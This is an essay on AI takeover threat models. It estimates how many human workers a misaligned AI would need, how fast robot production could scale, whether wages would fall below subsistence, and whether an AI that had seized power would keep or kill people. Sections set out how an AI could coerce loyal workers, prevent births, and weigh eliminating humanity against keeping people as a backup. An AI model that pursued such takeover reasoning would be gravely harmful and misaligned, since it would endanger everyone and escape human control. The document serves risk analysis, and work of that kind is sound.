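Whether an AI needs millions of workers or thousands affects how it could get them. An AI that needs tens of millions would have to rule a large society or live with one, and a strike or revolt could spread faster than the AI could respond. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds, it could rely on people it had coerced or who had joined it willingly. Ten thousand people is about one in every 800,000 alive today, so the AI might find that many volunteers even if almost everyone opposed it.

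If an AI depended on ten thousand workers rather than millions, each would be harder to replace and so would have more power to stop the AI by refusing to work. But the AI could also watch them much more closely, pay them extremely well, and keep them away from anyone who might change their minds. If it could guide them through every task, it could choose them for loyalty rather than skill.

Most people could therefore lose the protection of being useful well before robots could do everything.

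### What humanoid robots do now

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing quickly from a very small base. Companies shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) gives the newest figures, which are more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year.

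Few of them do anything that an AI needs. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performances | 33.6% |
| Research and producing training data | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

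Manufacturing and logistics together took about 3,900 robots. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from places such as theme parks and shops, while factories and warehouses were still running trials.

WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports different figures from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, which counted 19,100 humanoids in the first half of the year and classed more than 70% as "industrial and commercial". The two firms may disagree less than it seems, since a robot that greets customers in a shop could count as commercial. Manufacturers also disagree about whether a robot with a humanlike torso on wheels is a humanoid.

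The International Federation of Robotics counted humanoid robots for the first time this year and found that only about 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*. Many buyers wanted them to produce training data rather than to work, and carmakers testing humanoids typically had fewer than ten.

Forecasters have expected faster progress in factories. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking would account for 72% of new humanoids in 2027. The share of shipments going to manufacturing and logistics would have to rise from about 18% to that level in little more than a year.

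### From thousands of robots to a hundred million

Shipments can still grow very fast once robots are worth buying. Forethought notes that the world's total number of robots of all kinds last took six years to double. It estimates that the number might double in about a year if cheap and abundant AI were available to run today's machines.

Forethought reached that figure in two ways. The simpler way was to estimate how long factories would take to produce as much value as they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of machinery and buildings they used. At that rate, they would take about two years to match the value of their machinery and buildings. Forethought thinks very capable AI might make them two to four times as productive, which would cut the time to a year or less.

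The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that worked day and night and did the work of six people could earn $240,000 a year and repay its cost in five months. But robots that multiplied this fast would also have to build new factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive. After allowing for this and for cheaper AI labour, Forethought again estimates a doubling time of about a year, though it expects doublings in the real world to take a few years at first.

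Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoids a year, roughly the figure Cotra used in the debate, and that an AI's goal is for them to make 100 million a year. Production would have to double about 13.3 times (log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3). Starting instead from the third-quarter figure of 16,000, or 64,000 a year, it would have to double about 10.6 times (log₂(100,000,000/64,000) ≈ 10.6).

| Time per doubling | Starting from 10,000 a year | Starting from 64,000 a year |
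|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 80 years | 64 years |
| 2 years | 27 years | 21 years |
| 1 year | 13.3 years | 10.6 years |
| 6 months | 6.6 years | 5.3 years |

The newer starting point saves less than three years if production doubles annually, and the speed of doubling matters far more. Growth might also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought thinks the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate took three doublings to double each time, and the first doubling took a year, production would go from 64,000 to 100 million in about five and a half years.

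An AI might not need 100 million robots. If 30 million people sustain today's AI, and one robot working around the clock could cover three human shifts, 10 million robots would be enough. If annual production doubled every year from 64,000, there would be that many in about seven years, provided none wore out.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion good robots, which is consistent with doubling every year. He and Cotra therefore disagree more about when there will be a good robot than about how fast factories could multiply it. The doublings should be counted only from when robots can do the work, and most of the 64,000 robots can't.

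*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines what would limit robot production if capable robots suddenly appeared. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but they consider this trend unreliable because the numbers are tiny and few buyers want the robots for real work. Most parts are plentiful, and the tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about three million of one type a year and a humanoid needs six of them, so current supply would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year, even if nobody else used any. Skilful hands would make the shortage worse, because some designs have about 50 motors in each hand.

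Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even for the lower range, production would have to double more than once a year from now on. Ordinary market forecasts assume slower growth. The research firms Smart Analytics Global and IDC (2026) both expect about half a million in 2030, which would mean production doubling roughly every 16 months.

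Robot factories need people too. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. That is few compared with the number of people the robots could replace. Denain and Rivière assume human managers are in charge and leave out robots that help build more robots, so a very capable AI might move faster.

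### What would settle the dispute

Cotra and Lee largely agreed on what to watch over the next two or three years: how quickly robots' hands improve, how many humanoid robots companies make, and what those robots cost to buy and repair. Cotra would also make her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stopped improving.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do a lot of work if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Shipments are now rising rapidly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lee had in mind robots that companies buy to do work. A better test would be to count the humanoids doing paid work in factories, mines and power stations, and record how many hours they run between repairs, though manufacturers seldom publish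 the second figure.

Cotra and Lee disagree about specialised machines. Cotra would count any automation of the AI supply chain as progress, whether by humanoids or self-driving trucks. Lee thinks specialised machines could spread everywhere and still leave people with an essential share of the work, so he would watch for humanoids that can take over a person's job without changes to the workplace. If robotics advances quickly but companies buy few humanoids, he will conclude that people remain hard to replace.

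Both positions depend on how many people AI would need if everyone else disappeared. Cotra wants researchers to estimate that number and track it over time. Robot shipments are a poor substitute, because they could double every year for several years without much reducing the number of people needed if most of the robots went to theme parks.

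## Whether an AI would keep people it no longer needed

If robots learn to do every job an AI needs done, the AI would no longer need people, so it could kill everyone and keep running. People might still survive if the AI found their work worth paying for or cared about them even slightly.

### Trade with a partner that is better at everything

Some economists think people will always have useful work, however good machines become. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes Joel Mokyr and two co-authors, who based this claim in 2015 on the law of comparative advantage. Under this law, a skilled worker and an unskilled one can both gain by dividing up tasks, even if the skilled worker is better at all of them, because the skilled worker can't do every task at once. Maxwell Tabarrok applies the same law to human-level AI in *AGI will not make labor worthless*.

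Suppose an AI owns a robot that can make 40 batteries or 20 shelves in a day, and a person can make 2 batteries or 4 shelves. The robot is better at both, but for each shelf it makes, it makes two fewer batteries, while the person makes only half a battery fewer. If they trade shelves for batteries one for one, the person can make 4 shelves, trade 2 of them, and end the day with 2 shelves and 2 batteries. Working alone, the person could have made 2 shelves and only 1 battery. The AI gives up 2 batteries to get 2 shelves, instead of the 4 it would have given up by having the robot make them, so both sides gain.

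The example leaves out what it takes to keep the person alive. The AI would trade at most 8 batteries for the person's 4 shelves, because making the shelves itself would mean making 8 fewer batteries. But the person needs land and energy, mainly for food, and the AI could use that land and energy to run more robots.

| Land and energy one person needs, compared with one robot | Batteries the AI could make with it each day | Highest daily wage | Share of the person's needs that the wage covers |
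|---|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 2 | 8 | 400% |
| One fifth | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| The same | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Four times as much | 160 | 8 | 5% |

The last row may be the most realistic. Yudkowsky notes in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a human body runs on about 100 watts. A working robot might use 500. If food were as easy to produce as electricity, the person would just break even. But crops usually store 1% or less of the sunlight that reaches them, while solar panels convert about 20%, so feeding a person takes at least 20 times as much land as powering a machine that uses the same energy.

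This matters only when robots are plentiful enough to compete for land. An AI with a few thousand robots and a whole continent has no better use for a wheat field, so food stays cheap and people's work is valuable. This is the case in Forethought's period of AI-directed human labour, when people could become much richer. The wage falls below subsistence later, when robots compete for land, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in shelves.

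Matthew Barnett makes the general case in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). In the model, an economy's output is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c,

where A is technology, L is labour, K is machines and buildings, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. AI that can do any job counts as labour. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, so if labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of n^(−c). If c is 0.1, for example, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage and a millionfold expansion cuts it to a quarter.

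That is a slow decline, and doubling A would cancel the first halving. Barnett accepts that faster innovation could keep wages high for many years, but expects innovation to slow as technology approaches physical limits. Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

People who owned land or shares in AI companies could live well without wages. Tabarrok gives human ownership of AI as one reason people won't be displaced as horses were. That is a good reason if AI respects property, but a misaligned AI that had taken over might not. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the theory assumes each side owns itself and can refuse to trade. A conquering AI could give people the jobs they were comparatively best at and still leave them too little to live on. It could also take their land,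 which might be worth more to it than their work.

### What happened to working horses

Horses are the best-documented case of a cultivated population that lost its function. For a long time, new machines created more work for them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that a horse could pull about 50 times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, and that railways replaced long-distance coaches but needed horses to carry goods to and from stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Engines then became good enough to replace horses in almost all their work.

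Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives these figures for the United States:

| Year | Horses and mules |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million |
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million |

The population fell by 88% in 45 years. Meanwhile the number of tractors on farms rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026).

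Upkeep helped decide the outcome, as in the example of the batteries and shelves. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) estimate in *Reshaping the Landscape* that American horses and mules ate the crops from about 93 million acres in 1915, which is about 3.5 acres per animal. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, making horses cheaper to feed, but this only slowed their replacement.

The early decline in farm horses and mules must have come largely from farmers breeding fewer of them. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that inspected slaughterhouses took only 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940. Many farmers kept their old horses out of affection. The slaughterhouses' share later rose, averaging about 40% from 1948 to 1958, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. An AI could also shrink the human population by preventing births. Even if it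 never killed anyone, preventing all births would leave almost nobody alive after a century.

Horse numbers then recovered because people enjoyed riding them. About a decade after the low point, Time's *Return of the Horse* reported more than 7 million, 85% of them saddle horses. Kilby gives an industry estimate of 9.2 million for 2003, and EquiManagement's *Horse Industry Statistics Veterinarians Should Know* gives 6.7 million from a 2023 survey. These surveys used different methods, and the official count for 1960 probably missed many horses kept for pleasure, so the recovery may be smaller than it looks. The latest figure is about a quarter of the 1915 peak, a fraction that would equal about two billion people if applied to today's human population.

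The comparison with horses is too gloomy in some ways, because horses couldn't learn new trades, use machines to become more productive, or own the tractors that replaced them. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) answers the objection that horses were displaced even though they must have had a comparative advantage in something. He argues that people and AI are less perfect substitutes than horses and engines were. That may hold for a long time, but it assumes some lasting difference between what people and AI can do, and a general-purpose AI with good robots would leave few such differences.

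In another way the comparison is too hopeful, because the people who replaced horses liked them. Soares makes this point in *But why would the AI kill us?* and adds that an AI that liked having people around would be safe, but that nobody knows how to build one. Horses also posed no danger to their owners, whereas people an AI no longer needed might build a better AI.

### How little an AI would have to care

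Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that an AI might need to care about people only a tiny amount to keep them alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he imagines that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. He thinks that if they had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial growth that made Earth uninhabitable.

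But these AIs could prevent this while giving up very little. They could move people into shelters, which Greenblatt thinks would probably delay the AIs' growth by less than a month. The AIs would ultimately seek the resources of other galaxies, which drift out of reach over billions of years, so a short delay would lose them well under a billionth of the total. Leaving Earth itself habitable might delay them longer, but he thinks this would probably lose them less than a billionth too.

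He then estimates the chances, assuming that a takeover has already happened:

1. The AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive (85%).
2. A small motive is enough, which it might not be if the AIs were impatient, were racing each other, or never got round to acting on it (80%). Multiplying the two gives 68%, or about 70%.
3. Some AIs would care more than slightly, and some might not want rapid growth. This raises the chance that most people survive industrial growth to about 75%. In the other 25%, growth kills a large share of humanity, and in 15% it kills everyone.
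4. The AIs might want to kill people, or change them beyond recognition, for its own sake. This adds a 4% chance of extinction.
5. Killing people might help the AIs to take power or keep it. If industrial growth has not already caused extinction, Greenblatt expects this to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Greenblatt's figures assume an AI takeover and don't estimate how likely one is. The chances of extinction he gives add up to 24%, or about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about 50% of people. Survivors would still have lost control of their future. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

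### Whether even a small motive is likely

Much of Greenblatt's 85% comes from the possibility that someone else would reward the AIs for sparing people. The AIs might meet aliens who cared about humanity. They might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict the other's reasoning. For example, people in some unreachable part of reality who had kept control of their AI might treat other AIs well if those AIs would spare their own makers.

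In the LessWrong comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later put the chance that AIs would care enough by themselves at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give them a motive at about 75%, if they took such trades seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. A reader of the Redwood Research version gave no more than 10–15% for all sources of slight caring combined, and only 1% for the AI's own preferences. The reader thought that training that succeeded well enough to make an AI value people as they are would probably have prevented the takeover too.

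The table applies Greenblatt's 80% to each figure and leaves out his later adjustments.

| Estimate | Chance of a small motive | Chance that it exists and is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, counting trade | 85% | 68% |
| Greenblatt, without trade | 35% | 28% |
| The sceptical reader, at most | 15% | 12% |

More than half of the protection in the first row therefore comes from trade with aliens or with strangers nobody can contact. There is no evidence on whether an AI would make such trades. Greenblatt has also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity, from about 25% to perhaps 35%.

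Another objection is that an agent that cares slightly about something may spend none of its resources on it. A shopper who valued peaches at $5 and apples at five cents would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. If sparing Earth meant giving up one galaxy of a hundred billion stars, an AI would lose about 12 stars for every person alive, and it might prefer the stars. Greenblatt replies that people often care in a different way, and that most would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, however useful. He thinks AI could plausibly acquire a similar respect for existing beings. His critics think this is a human habit that a very capable AI would be unlikely to share.

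The alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes Greenblatt's side in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks people would spend far more than that on many odd goals, such as treating fictional characters well. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI could spare the resources to let people survive, but disagrees with Christiano about whether it would want to. His essay for MIRI compares Earth's share of the Sun's light, about 4.5 ten-billionths, to the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would not give a stranger $77 just for asking, though he agrees that Arnault would spend it on something he wanted.

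An AI might also care about something that only resembles people. Soares expects that an AI with a faint interest in humanity would probably build an improved imitation of it. Others suggest that it would scan people's brains and store the copies in case somebody wanted them later. Greenblatt counts copying people against their will as death, unless they would accept it on reflection. He also counts it as death if the copy never runs. Estimates of survival therefore depend partly on which copies count as survivors.

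### Whether some people would survive and others die

Some critics think Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in which billions die and billions live. People would fight an AI that was boiling the oceans, and they would either stop it early or give it a reason to kill them all. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths can rise very quickly. An AI strong enough to kill half of humanity despite resistance could probably kill the rest.

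This argument is persuasive for an open war over human survival, but less so for other routes. An AI might use a pandemic or a nuclear war to take power and then stop, because the survivors could no longer threaten it. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of people. Industrial growth could also make some regions uninhabitable before others.

To predict more deaths than Greenblatt does, a critic who holds the all-or-nothing view also has to argue that the AI would usually choose to kill everyone. If every takeover killed either everyone or almost nobody, expected deaths of 50% would mean a 50% chance of extinction, twice Greenblatt's figure. But the critic could instead accept his 25% chance of extinction, and expected deaths would then also be only about 25%.

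### People as insurance and as a threat

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep some of them as a backup. All its copies might share a flaw that disabled them at once, as in Lo and Zhao's model, or a solar storm might destroy its electronics. Human brains would be unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time, so people might be able to repair it. Brennan-Marquez's parable of the bees gave a different reason to keep people: an AI might one day find new jobs for them.

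To keep a crew that could do the repairs, the AI would have to maintain a skilled population with tools, spare parts and practice. A few thousand people living in a nature reserve could not restart a chip plant. It might take fewer resources to store older computers underground or to build backup machines on a different design, and these, unlike people, wouldn't have plans of their own.

People who could rebuild an AI could also build a rival. Soares considers the risk of another superintelligence a sufficient reason for an indifferent AI to kill everyone. He thinks this would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent it. Another participant in the discussion replies that several AI guards for every person would take few resources compared with producing that person's food. Christiano adds that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make people almost harmless using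 less than a trillionth of its resources.

Since keeping people would be so cheap, small risks could decide the matter. Let r be the chance that people rescue the AI from a disaster it couldn't survive alone, and t the chance that they ruin it. Let k be the cost of keeping and guarding them, and v the value it places on them for their own sake, both as shares of everything it hopes to gain. It keeps them if

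r + v > t + k.

These figures are invented:

| Situation | r | v | t | k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has just taken power, and people can still fight back | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | It removes them |
| It is secure and indifferent | 1 in 10 billion | 0 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | It removes them |
| It is secure and cares slightly | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | It keeps them |
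| It is indifferent and doubts its own reliability, but people are under guard | 1 in a million | 0 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | It keeps some of them |

An AI that cares slightly about people would spare them in the third row but not in the first, where the threat outweighs that care by a factor of a million. Greenblatt similarly concludes that a tiny motive to spare people could protect them from industrial growth but would do little to stop an AI from killing them to win power. He also expects weaker AIs to kill more people, because they would be less sure of winning without doing so.

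But trying to remove people is also risky, because it could provoke a stronger response and the AI could lose its human allies. Greenblatt notes that in AI 2027 the AIs gained almost nothing by killing people at the end, and that killing large numbers earlier would only have endangered their plans. An AI that could become stronger without a fight might never gain much from mass killing.

Rivalry between AIs would probably make things worse for people they no longer needed. In Thompson's model, competition protected people because they could take their work to another AI, but people whom no AI needed would not have that option. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is that AIs at war with each other would grab resources or rush their growth. One of them could lose the war by delaying a few days, even though the delay would barely set back AIs as a whole.

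The AI's goals matter as well:

- **Unlimited goals.** An AI that always wants more energy has a use for Earth's land and sunlight, so people need some other protection.
- **Limited goals.** An AI that needed only a small, fixed amount of energy could leave people alone. Yudkowsky doubts that this would last, because companies would replace an unambitious AI with one that achieved more.
- **Urgent goals.** An impatient AI would mind even a month's delay. It would also have less to gain from insurance that might not pay off for centuries.
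- **Goals that need Earth in particular.** An AI that wanted to turn the planet into one large data centre could not simply go elsewhere.
- **Respect for existing beings.** An AI that had absorbed this norm from human culture might leave people alone even if it would never have chosen to create them.

People would probably be in most danger soon after an AI stopped needing them, while it still had reason to fear them. But the AI would also know least then about how well its machines worked without human help, so it would have the most reason to keep some people as a backup. A cautious AI might therefore keep its engineers for some years after it could manage without them, but the need for a backup would give it no reason to keep anyone else.
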